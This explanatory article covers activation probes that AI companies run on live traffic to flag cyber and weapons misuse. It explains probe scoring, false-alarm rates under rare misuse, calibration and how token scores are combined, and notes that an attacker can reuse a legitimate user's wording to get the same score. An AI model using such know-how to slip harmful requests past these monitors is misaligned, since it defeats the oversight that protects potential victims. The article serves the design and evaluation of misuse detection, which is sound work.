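# Thresholds and false alarms in probe-based detection of AI misuse

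## Harm probes, flags and dual-use users

A harm probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a large language model and scores how likely an exchange with a user is to be harmful. AI companies use harm probes to find people who want a model's help with serious wrongdoing, mainly cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. When the score passes a threshold the company has set, the system flags the exchange. The user may then have to wait, get an answer from a weaker model, or get no answer.

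Lowering a probe's threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more people who have done nothing wrong. This tradeoff matters because security staff and biologists ask many of the same questions as attackers. The number of legitimate users a company interrupts depends on its threshold, how common misuse is, and what happens after the first flag.

### From activations to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the text before it. The model uses these numbers, called activations or hidden states, to produce its next token. They also carry information about the subject and intent of the text, which a classifier can learn to detect.

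The simplest classifier of this kind is a linear probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compute its output at each token in essentially this way:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list with one weight for each activation, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The result is the raw score, or logit, which can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the logit into a value between 0 and 1. A logit of −4 becomes about 0.02, a logit of 0 becomes 0.5, and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95. To train the probe, engineers leave the language model unchanged and adjust w and b until exchanges labeled harmful score high and exchanges labeled harmless score low.

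Each training label applies to a whole exchange, both the user's input and the model's response. In live use, the probe has to score each token as it arrives, before the exchange is complete, and a single odd token could trigger a flag. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits over 16 tokens during training and keep a running average in live use.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate probe, the Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its own model. It has about 350,000 trainable parameters and a small memory that carries information forward from earlier tokens. In one harmful request plotted token by token, the score starts near zero and rises as the request continues, and the system flags the conversation at the first token whose score exceeds the threshold.

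The main attraction of probes is that they need little extra computation. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads every exchange. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that this could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses numbers that the first model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, takes about 377 thousand operations per token. They count 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, and one multiplication and one addition per activation. Running even a small separate model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

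That estimate covers only the arithmetic. A real service also has to move the activations to the probe, and it may hold back each token until the score arrives. With 64 simultaneous users, Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% loss of output when the probe shared a processor with the model and 0.6% when it had its own. These losses are small enough that a company can score every token of its traffic, but doing so exposes every user to the probe's mistakes.

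### Right and wrong flags

The decision whether to flag an exchange has four possible outcomes. The system can flag a harmful exchange (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative). It can flag a benign exchange (a false positive, or false alarm) or let it through (a true negative). The table gives invented counts for 10,000 exchanges and assumes that 1 in 100 is harmful, a rate chosen to keep the numbers readable.

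| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign exchanges | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All exchanges | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the system flags. Here it is 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign exchanges that the system flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.
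- Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. Here it is 90 out of 189, or about 48%.
- The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the system flags, rightly or wrongly. Here it is 189 out of 10,000, or 1.9%.

An operating point is a threshold together with the error rates it produces. If the company raises the threshold, both numbers in the "Flagged" column fall or stay the same, so the company cannot cut false alarms without risking lower recall.

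The flag rate is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate. A company can read the flag rate from its logs, but it can compute the other three rates only after someone has decided which exchanges were harmful. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report on production traffic, about one exchange in 2,000, is a flag rate. False alarms therefore make up at most 0.05% of that traffic, but the figure alone is not enough to determine how many of the flags were mistakes.

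### Units of counting

The table counts exchanges. Published figures often count something else, and the choice of unit can change a rate a great deal.

The smallest unit is the token, because the probe scores each token. Alfano and colleagues group tokens into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation, and give each chunk the score of its highest-scoring token. An exchange is a user's input plus the response. A session, or trace, is a whole conversation or AI agent run, which may include many exchanges and tool calls, such as commands the agent executes on a computer. The largest unit is the user, who may open hundreds of sessions.

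For the Iris probe, one flagged chunk is enough to flag the whole session. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their thresholds by session, since a single false flag can interrupt benign work. Their test sessions contain about 19 scored chunks on average. If every chunk in a benign session of that length had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about 17% of such sessions would contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster in the same sessions, so the true share would usually be lower, but still well above 1%.

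The main result measures detection by chunk but false alarms by session. The probe detects 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test set, at thresholds chosen to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a separate validation set. (On the test set, it flagged 5.44% of benign sessions.) A reader who took the 5% as a share of chunks would greatly overestimate how often the probe wrongly flags a chunk.

Counting false alarms by user matters because some consequences apply to the whole account. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), accounts that reach set risk levels may get deeper automated review and, in certain cases, manual review. A person who does security work with a model all day gives the probe far more chances to be wrong than a person who asks for a recipe once a week. The error rate per exchange is probably also higher for the security worker.

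### Dual-use users

A dual-use user is someone whose legitimate work needs knowledge or tools that could also help an attacker. Such users can differ widely, as three examples show.

The first is a penetration tester, whom companies hire to break into their own systems and report the weaknesses. The work deliberately imitates an attacker's. Anthropic's published list of cyber uses for the model Claude Fable 5 places penetration testing under "high-risk dual use", and the company expects to block it until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. Under such a policy, the classifier works as intended when it flags the tester, but the tester still loses the model's help. Whether a flag counts as a false positive therefore depends partly on what the company treats as harmful, and two companies with the same false-positive rate may interrupt very different numbers of honest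 professionals.

The second is a virology student who wants to know why their cell cultures keep failing. OpenAI lists troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of the dual-use laboratory help it restricts, since the same advice could remove an obstacle for someone trying to make a weapon. OpenAI runs a separate access program for vetted life-sciences organizations.

The third is a developer who checks their own code for security holes before releasing it. This case is often easy. The list for Fable 5 classes fixing a simple or already identified flaw as benign. Looking for flaws that other tools can also find is "low-risk dual use", although Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of such requests as a safety margin. Finding flaws that no other widely available model can find is high-risk, and Anthropic aims to block it. The developer's category therefore depends on how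 well hidden the flaw is, which the developer can hardly know in advance. Anthropic loosened this rule in the next version, Fable 5.1, which allows all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

Two people can request the same task for different reasons. One writes, "A client has hired me to test its staff login page. Find a way past it and list what you can reach." The other writes, "This company fired me last week. Find a way past its staff login page and list what you can reach." A probe can pick up the difference between the first person's permission and the second person's grudge, because the words that express it change the model's activations.

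But the fired employee can also type the first request. The model computes its activations from the text it receives, so the same text in the same context produces the same activations and the same score, whoever types it. Any threshold therefore stops both people or neither. Anthropic distinguishes legitimate from harmful work in this category by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", and a conversation contains only the user's own claims about both.

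Longer sessions give a probe more evidence. In a synthetic session from Alfano and colleagues, a user presents the destruction of a company's billing records as routine offboarding. The Iris probe flagged both the request and the model's compliance, while Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the same text, flagged neither at its corresponding threshold. However, an administrator who really was retiring an old system might send similar instructions. The training labels have the same limit, because a language model assigned them from the conversation alone. When its answers to a set of policy questions did not lead to one verdict, the chunk received no label and was excluded from both training and testing, so the published error rates probably omit some of the most ambiguous dual-use material.

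A hard negative is a benign request that closely resembles a harmful one, such as the tester's. Over-triggering means flagging ordinary traffic unrelated to the harmful domain, such as a question about a holiday itinerary. Both problems make cybersecurity difficult. Kramár and colleagues observe that harmful cyber requests are very similar to common defensive ones and somewhat similar to ordinary programming requests, which are even more common.

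### The route of a flagged exchange

The three largest American AI developers now run probes on live traffic. Anthropic screens all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 with a probe, according to the model's September 2026 system card. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini models. OpenAI introduced probes, which it calls activation classifiers, on the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6 in July 2026.

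In the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, a high probe score usually triggers a second check before the system blocks the user. Suppose the penetration tester's request pushes the score over the threshold. At Anthropic, the exchange goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines its output with the probe's to decide whether to block. If it blocks, the older Claude Opus 4.8 takes over the request on most interfaces. At OpenAI, the reply pauses on the screen while a separate check runs, then resumes or ends. If the second check clears the tester, they may notice only a short delay.

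If the flags continue, OpenAI may review the account. It may then apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for a trusted-access program or, in more worrying cases, suspend or ban the account. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

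## How the rarity of misuse limits what a flag means

Nearly all of a probe's flags can be false alarms even when it correctly classifies 99.95% of benign exchanges. Benign exchanges are so much more common than harmful ones that the 0.05% flagged by mistake can outnumber all the misuse.

### Deriving precision

Precision depends on the base rate (the share of all exchanges that are real misuse), the recall and the false-positive rate. Call these π, r and f. Among N exchanges, πN are harmful, and the system flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are benign, and the system flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

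precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Bayes' rule is a theorem for reversing a conditional probability. A company can test how often its probe flags exchanges it already knows to be harmful. When the probe flags an exchange in live use, the company needs the reverse, the probability that a flagged exchange is harmful.

Suppose a company handles a million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful. Its probe has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The probe flags 9 of the 10 harmful exchanges and about 500 of the 999,990 benign ones. Its precision is therefore 9 out of 509, or about 1.8%.

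The base rate of 10 in a million is an assumption. The false-positive rate of 0.05% matches the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on production traffic, and the two rates are nearly equal when misuse is this rare. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, equals recall times the base rate, divided by the flag rate. If a system flags 0.05% of traffic and only 0.001% is harmful, at most 2% of its flags can be correct, even if it catches all of the harmful traffic.

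The same rule is easier to use in odds, the number of harmful exchanges for each benign one:

odds after a flag = π/(1 − π) × r/f

The first term is the prior odds of misuse, here about 1 to 100,000. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the probe is to flag a harmful exchange than a benign one, here 0.9/0.0005, or 1,800. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 56, the same 1.8% probability as before. The flag is strong evidence of misuse, but the prior odds were so low that the exchange is still almost certainly benign.

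For a flag to be as likely right as wrong, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 100,000. With recall at 90%, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, or one false flag in every 111,000 benign exchanges. Increasing recall to 100%, so that the probe caught all 10 harmful exchanges, would raise precision only from 1.8% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.5%.

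In the table, the probe stays the same and only the base rate changes. The last column gives the false-positive rate at which half of all flags would be correct.

| Base rate | True flags per million exchanges | False flags per million exchanges | Precision | False-positive rate for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 495 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 64% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 500 | 15% | 0.009% |
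| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 500 | 1.8% | 0.0009% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 500 | 0.18% | 0.00009% |

The number of false flags barely changes from row to row, because nearly all the traffic is benign in every case. The probe therefore wrongly interrupts about the same number of users in each row, but the amount of misuse the company catches does change.

### Axelsson's argument

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied Bayes' rule to software that monitors a network for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. His example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

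Axelsson then imagined a small office network with a couple of dozen users, producing a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about 10 records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 benign records, 66% of its alarms would be real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure falls only to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

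Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions. Designers should therefore judge the false-alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect, because almost any detector looks good when judged against the volume of benign activity. Several of the published detectors he compared with his requirement had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close, but he left open whether their results would hold up in real use.

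In Axelsson's scenario, one security officer who has other duties receives the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how such officers respond to false alarms, so he used research on operators of power stations, mills and ships. From it he judged that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

This part applies only partly to harm probes, because a second classifier usually checks a probe's flag. Repeated false alarms don't make that classifier less attentive, and it can raise precision before anyone blocks the user. The arithmetic applies in full, as does Axelsson's main caveat that his base rate was a guess, which he wanted replaced with measurements.

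### Precision in published tests

Test sets usually contain a far higher share of harmful material than live traffic does, so precision measured on them overstates precision in live use. *SITO* (2026) evaluated a commercial text-safety service whose detector for gambling-related harm made no false flags on a test set balanced between harmful and harmless texts, giving a measured precision of 100%. But the set held only 236 texts, too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 3.2%. Using that rate and a similarly cautious estimate of recall, *SITO* calculates that precision could be as low as 20% if 1% of real texts were harmful.

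The AUROC, a common summary score, hides the same problem because it does not depend on how common harmful items are. It is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of attacks by outsiders who take control of someone else's AI agent. This threat differs from misuse by the user, but the statistics are the same. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision was 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. When 0.1% were attacks, precision fell to 0.4%. Both precision figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 4, which is far too small for events this rare.

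In the same experiments, precision also depended on the kind of benign traffic. With the attack rate fixed at 2%, the detector's precision was 11.7% when all the benign runs were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% of them were hard negatives, and 3.9% when all of them were. A single false-positive rate is an average over the benign traffic the tester chose, so a harm probe that looks precise on general chat could be much less precise on a platform used mainly by security engineers.

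*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare threats, but warns that both can mislead if the test data contain too many attacks. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, avoids this problem by measuring error rates and using Bayes' rule to calculate precision at a stated base rate. This method works for any detector if a realistic base rate is available.

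### What companies publish about real base rates

The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish do not include a base rate for cyber or biological misuse. The closest figures are forecasts in the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI estimated that, of every 100,000 conversation turns with the Sol version, about 8.6 would break its harassment policy, about 70 would contain disallowed sexual content, and about 20 would contain disallowed responses about mental health.

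To make these forecasts, OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used automatic labeling to find replies that broke its policies. This gives the rate of bad replies, but a harm probe's base rate also has to include bad requests. If someone asks for help with an attack and the model refuses, the exchange is not counted in the forecast, although a company would want to know about the request.

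The sample is also a poor place to look for attackers. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, and anyone planning a crime has an obvious reason to opt out. Serious cyber misuse may happen mostly in other products. In an Anthropic study published in June 2026, 80% of the malicious accounts had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

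Labeling errors matter more as the behavior gets rarer. OpenAI cautions that its labels may be imprecise for uncommon behavior, and Bayes' rule explains why. If a labeler wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, it would report about 10 violations per 100,000 turns even if there were none, more than the forecast rate for harassment.

Sample size also limits how rare a behavior can be before the method can no longer estimate its rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes the method, covers about 1.3 million conversations and reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The rate of 1 in 100,000 assumed above would be barely common enough to estimate, and a rate of 1 in a million would be too rare.

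The GPT-5.6 card reports recall for OpenAI's misuse monitors on a deliberately difficult test set: 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. It gives no false-positive rate or base rate, so a reader cannot work out the monitors' precision. The model-safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no forecast per 100,000 turns. Its main results come from challenging prompts, and OpenAI notes that error rates on these do not represent average traffic.

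Threat reports count actual misuse, but they don't give the total number of accounts needed to calculate how common it is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but does not report how many accounts were active in that period. If there were 10 million, the 832 would be about 1 in 12,000; if there were 100 million, about 1 in 120,000. Even with the right total, the rate would be too low, because the 832 include only banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the attacker's techniques, and a count of bans omits everyone the company failed to detect.

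The study also found that the share of these accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. This change is among banned users, and improved detection may explain some of it, so it does not show that misuse became a larger share of all traffic.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including cyber operations and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and states that they are not typical misuse, so counting them would not show how common misuse is.

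Anthropic's total number of bans is much larger but even harder to interpret. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and reports banning 11.4 million in the first half of 2026. These totals cover violations of any policy, including use from unsupported countries. The page for 2025 does not break the bans down by type of harm or give the total number of accounts.

Even a reliable rate for abuse in general would be a poor substitute for the rate of the most serious abuse. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) makes this point about a system for finding abusive accounts on a large platform. Roughly 5% of the platform's accounts appeared abusive in some way, but accounts linked to child sexual abuse were probably orders of magnitude rarer. A classifier needs much lower error rates to reach the same precision on the rarer group. People seeking help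 with a biological weapon are presumably also a very small share of rule-breakers, although no published count shows how small.

### From exchanges to users

A false-positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible to someone who sends one message. Someone who uses a model all day at work might send 10,000 in a year. If the probe's errors were independent, so that one false flag made another no more or less likely, the chance of at least one in the year would be

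1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%

and the average number would be five. The chance is 39% for a user with 1,000 exchanges a year and about 5% for a user with 100.

Two published rates can look very different and still be compatible if one is measured per session and the other per exchange. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions fall back to an older model. That is up to a hundred times the rate of 0.05% of exchanges that Cunningham and colleagues reported for an earlier system. But if each session contained 100 exchanges and flags were independent, 0.05% per exchange would amount to about 5% per session.

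Real errors are not independent. A conversation that confuses the probe once will often continue on the same subject and confuse it again. Suppose false flags come in bursts of 10. The user with 10,000 exchanges still receives five a year on average, but now has only a 39% chance of receiving any. Errors can also follow the person, because people keep the same job and ask similar questions every week. If all the false flags fell on 5% of equally heavy users, each of them would receive about 100 a year and everyone else would receive none. In either case fewer people see a false flag, and those who do see many more. (Some groups of users do have higher false-positive rates than others.)

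This matters when a company uses flags to judge accounts. Suppose the million exchanges came from 1,000 users who sent 1,000 each, and one of them, an attacker, sent all 10 harmful ones. The base rate among users is then 1 in 1,000, a hundred times higher than among exchanges. But if the company reviews every account with at least one flag, and errors are independent, it will review about 393 innocent users along with the attacker. Only about 0.25% of the reviewed accounts are malicious, whereas 1.8% of flagged exchanges are harmful.

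*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same difficulty in computer networks. So few users are hackers that a user flagged by even a good detector may be more likely innocent than not. Acting on every signal is therefore expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond.

A simple approach is to wait for several flags before reviewing an account. If the company in the example reviewed only accounts with at least five flags, it would still almost certainly find the attacker, whose 10 harmful exchanges produce about nine flags. A given innocent user has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of reaching five. On average, roughly 85% of the accounts under review would be malicious. Attackers seem to return for more than one kind of help. The median account that Guru and colleagues studied had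 used the model for 16 different attack techniques.

That 85% depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that 10 of the innocent users are penetration testers, and that the probe wrongly flags 1% of their exchanges. Each tester then averages 10 flags, about as many as the attacker, and nearly all the testers reach the limit of five. The company would review about 10 testers for every attacker, and precision would fall to about 9%.

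## Turning probe scores into probabilities

A probe's score gives more information than a flag, which records only that the score passed the threshold. Because the sigmoid turns the score into a value between 0 and 1, it is easy to mistake for the probability of misuse. In live traffic, an input that scores 0.99 may have only about a 0.1% chance of being misuse.

The gap between a probe's score and the actual probability of harm comes from the training data. Training a probe takes many harmful examples, so engineers use a far higher share of them than live traffic contains. About 22% of the labeled chunks in the Iris probe's training set are harmful, and Alfano and colleagues weight the harmful and harmless classes equally, so the probe learns as though half of all chunks were harmful. At best, a score of 0.99 from such a probe means that the text would have a 99% chance of being harmful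 if half of all traffic were harmful.

### Correcting for the base rate

A company that knows its real base rate can correct the score with Bayes' rule. The correction is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because the probe's logit is already an estimate of the log-odds:

corrected logit = logit − ln(π₀/(1 − π₀)) + ln(π/(1 − π))

Here π₀ is the share of harmful examples in training, after any reweighting, and π is the base rate in live traffic. With balanced training, π₀ is 0.5 and the middle term is zero. A score of 0.99 has a logit of ln 99, or 4.60. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the last term is −11.51, so the corrected logit is −6.92. The sigmoid converts that to a probability of about 0.1%.

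The table applies the same correction to other scores from a probe with balanced training.

| Probe score | Chance of misuse at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.99999 | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

Rounding logged scores to two decimal places makes 0.999, 0.9999 and 0.99999 all appear as 1.00, although they imply very different chances of misuse at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Storing the logit avoids this problem.

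The correction also depends on a base rate that companies can usually only guess. If the true rate is a tenth of the guess, the corrected odds are ten times too high.

A more serious difficulty is that the correction changes only the proportions of harmful and benign traffic. It assumes that harmful exchanges get the same spread of scores in live use as in training, and that benign ones do too. When only the proportions change, statisticians call it label shift. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites work by Saerens and colleagues on adjusting a classifier's outputs for label shift.

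The assumption fails when the traffic itself changes. At a fixed setting, the Iris probe flagged 2.5% of benign sessions from Reflection AI's synthetic data, 6.9% from its deployment data and 9.6% from Handshake, a data vendor. It detected 97.8% of harmful synthetic sessions and 92.5% of harmful deployment sessions. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of misuse by about 39 in the synthetic data but by about 13 in the deployment data. A company that estimated probabilities from the synthetic sessions would overstate the odds of misuse in flagged deployment sessions by a factor of about three, even if its base rate were correct.

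### Fitting scores to labeled examples

Calibration methods adjust scores to match labeled examples that the probe did not see in training. Three methods are common.

Platt scaling replaces the score σ(z) with σ(Az + B), where z is the probe's logit. A scales the logit and B shifts it. The engineer chooses the values of A and B that give the labels in a set of labeled examples the highest probability. The base-rate correction is the special case in which A is 1 and B is calculated instead of fitted. Because Platt scaling fits only two numbers, a few hundred examples may be enough, provided that they include both classes. It works badly if the correct logit is not roughly a linear function of z.

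Temperature scaling fits one number, T, and replaces the score with σ(z/T), where z is the probe's logit. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. This helps when a probe is overconfident in both directions. But dividing a positive logit by a positive number leaves it positive, so temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it, and so cannot correct for a low base rate.

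Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The engineer sorts the labeled examples by score and assigns 1 to each harmful one and 0 to each benign one. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two into a block and gives every example in the block the block's average, repeating this until no value is lower than the one before it. Suppose six examples, from lowest score to highest, are benign, benign, harmful, benign, harmful and harmful. The third and fourth are out of order, so the method averages them, and the resulting probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

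This method can follow a curve of almost any shape, but it needs many more examples than Platt scaling. In this example, it gives the highest scores a 100% chance of harm based on two cases. It also gives every score in a block the same value, so a company can no longer place a threshold between those scores.

Platt scaling and isotonic regression give probabilities that reflect the mix of harmful and benign examples used to fit them. A random sample of live traffic would have the right mix, but it would contain almost no misuse to fit on. A company would therefore have to fit either method on a sample enriched with harmful examples, then apply the base-rate correction.

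### Why the tail is hard to check

A calibration curve shows whether the adjustment worked. To draw one, an engineer groups exchanges with similar scores and compares the average score in each group with the share that are harmful. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap between the two, with each group weighted by its size.

Weighting groups by size hides errors at the highest scores, where thresholds lie. Suppose that among a million exchanges a probe gives 509 a score of 0.99, and only 9 of them are harmful. The correct probability for that group is 1.8%, so the score is about 97 percentage points too high. But the group makes up only 0.05% of the traffic, so it adds only 0.0005 to the average. If the probe scored everything else correctly, its expected calibration error would look excellent even though its high scores were all far too high.

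Shire and Kim describe a similar problem in Biswas's work on detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. The detectors' scores were poorly calibrated on attacks, and a single error figure for all traffic can mask this.

Looking only at the highest scores reveals the problem but leaves very few cases to measure. Even if reviewers labeled all 509 exchanges perfectly, chance variation means that finding 9 harmful ones would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.8% to 3.3%. Labeling exchanges at random is impractical because, at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to read about 10 million exchanges to find 100 harmful ones.

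Companies can get more harmful examples by paying people, called red-teamers, to attack their systems. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers. That is plenty for comparing probes, but probabilities fitted to red-team attacks are accurate only if the probe gives similar scores to real attackers' requests.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) includes calibration curves for a related kind of probe. The probes' target was broader than misuse and included, for example, medical conversations where a mistake could cause serious harm. In most of the curves, the probes' scores were too low compared with labels from the language model GPT-4o. Calibration also varied between datasets and was particularly poor on two of the six, so one adjustment would not have corrected the scores on all of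 them.

These curves give little guidance about rare misuse. Half the examples in each test set were high-stakes, and the researchers had removed ambiguous cases. One of the two datasets on which the probe was poorly calibrated had only 86 test examples, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect that its curve is uneven because each group contained so few.

### From many token scores to one

Calibration also depends on how the system combines a probe's token scores into one score for a conversation. The simplest way is to take the mean of the logits. Suppose 20 of a conversation's 1,000 tokens express a harmful request and each have a logit of 6, while the rest each have a logit of −4. The mean is −3.8, almost the same as for a conversation with no harmful request.

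Taking the maximum gives 6, so the request stands out. The disadvantage is that one misread token can produce the same result. A moving average is a compromise. At each token, the system computes

vₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)vₜ₋₁

where zₜ is the current logit, vₜ₋₁ is the previous average and α sets how quickly old tokens fade. The conversation's score is the highest value that v reaches.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It computes two numbers for each token, a value and a relevance, and averages the values with weights proportional to the exponential of the relevance. Because the weights add up to 1, thousands of irrelevant tokens can still dilute a short harmful passage.

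Kramár and colleagues compared these approaches on cyber prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long attacks by inserting harmful requests into large amounts of ordinary code.

| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
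| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, with a maximum in live use | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then the maximum | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Both linear probes had a false-positive rate of about 1% on short, ordinary prompts. On long prompts, the probe that used the mean missed nearly every attack, while the one that used a moving average flagged more than one in eight benign prompts.

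A maximum raises benign scores in long conversations because it can never fall as more tokens arrive. Suppose a benign conversation's token logits follow a bell curve with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and are independent of each other. The highest logit will average about −2.2 in 100 tokens, −0.2 in 10,000 and 1.3 in a million. After the sigmoid, those are scores of about 0.10, 0.45 and 0.79, though nothing about the user's intent has changed. Real token scores are correlated, so the rise would be slower. (Alfano and colleagues also measured false flags in long sessions.)

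The same maximum score is therefore weaker evidence of misuse in a long conversation than in a short one, so a calibration fitted on short conversations will overstate the risk in long ones. This explains part of the table, because Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds using short prompts. A higher threshold for long prompts would have reduced the false flags but missed more attacks.

The best method also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, mean and attention probes did better overall than probes that took a maximum. The texts in these tests had at most about 4,000 tokens, and whether a situation was high-stakes often depended on the whole conversation rather than one passage.

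### Smoothing and the softmax-weighted loss

Training can prepare a classifier for this kind of use. Cunningham and colleagues train the Anthropic probe with its logits averaged over 16 tokens, so one token with a logit of 6 among 15 others at −4 gives an average of only about −3.4, while 16 tokens with a logit of 6 give 6. In live use, they replace this smoothing with a moving average that needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores.

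Labeling whole exchanges creates a second problem, which smoothing does not solve. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question, but one ends there and the other goes on to weapons. The first is labeled harmless and the second harmful, so ordinary training pushes the probe's score toward 0.5 throughout the shared opening. A streaming system acts on the score at each token, so the score should stay low until the harmful part begins.

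Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position's training error by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here z̄ₜ is the smoothed logit at position t, the sum runs over all scored positions s in the exchange, and τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. Only the highest-scoring position counts when τ is very small, and all positions count equally when it is very large.

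If an exchange has three scored positions with smoothed logits of −4, −2 and 3, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. When the exchange is harmful, the low scores in its harmless opening add almost nothing to the training error, which is 0.07 instead of the 2.06 it would be with equal weights. When the exchange is benign, the mistaken high score dominates, and the error is 3.0 instead of 1.1. The method therefore adds little penalty for low scores early in a harmful exchange, but a large one for a single confident false alarm in a benign exchange.

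In Anthropic's tests, each technique reduced the share of attacks that the probe missed, and using both reduced it the most. The full probe missed about 1.4% of the red-team attacks at a threshold that flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

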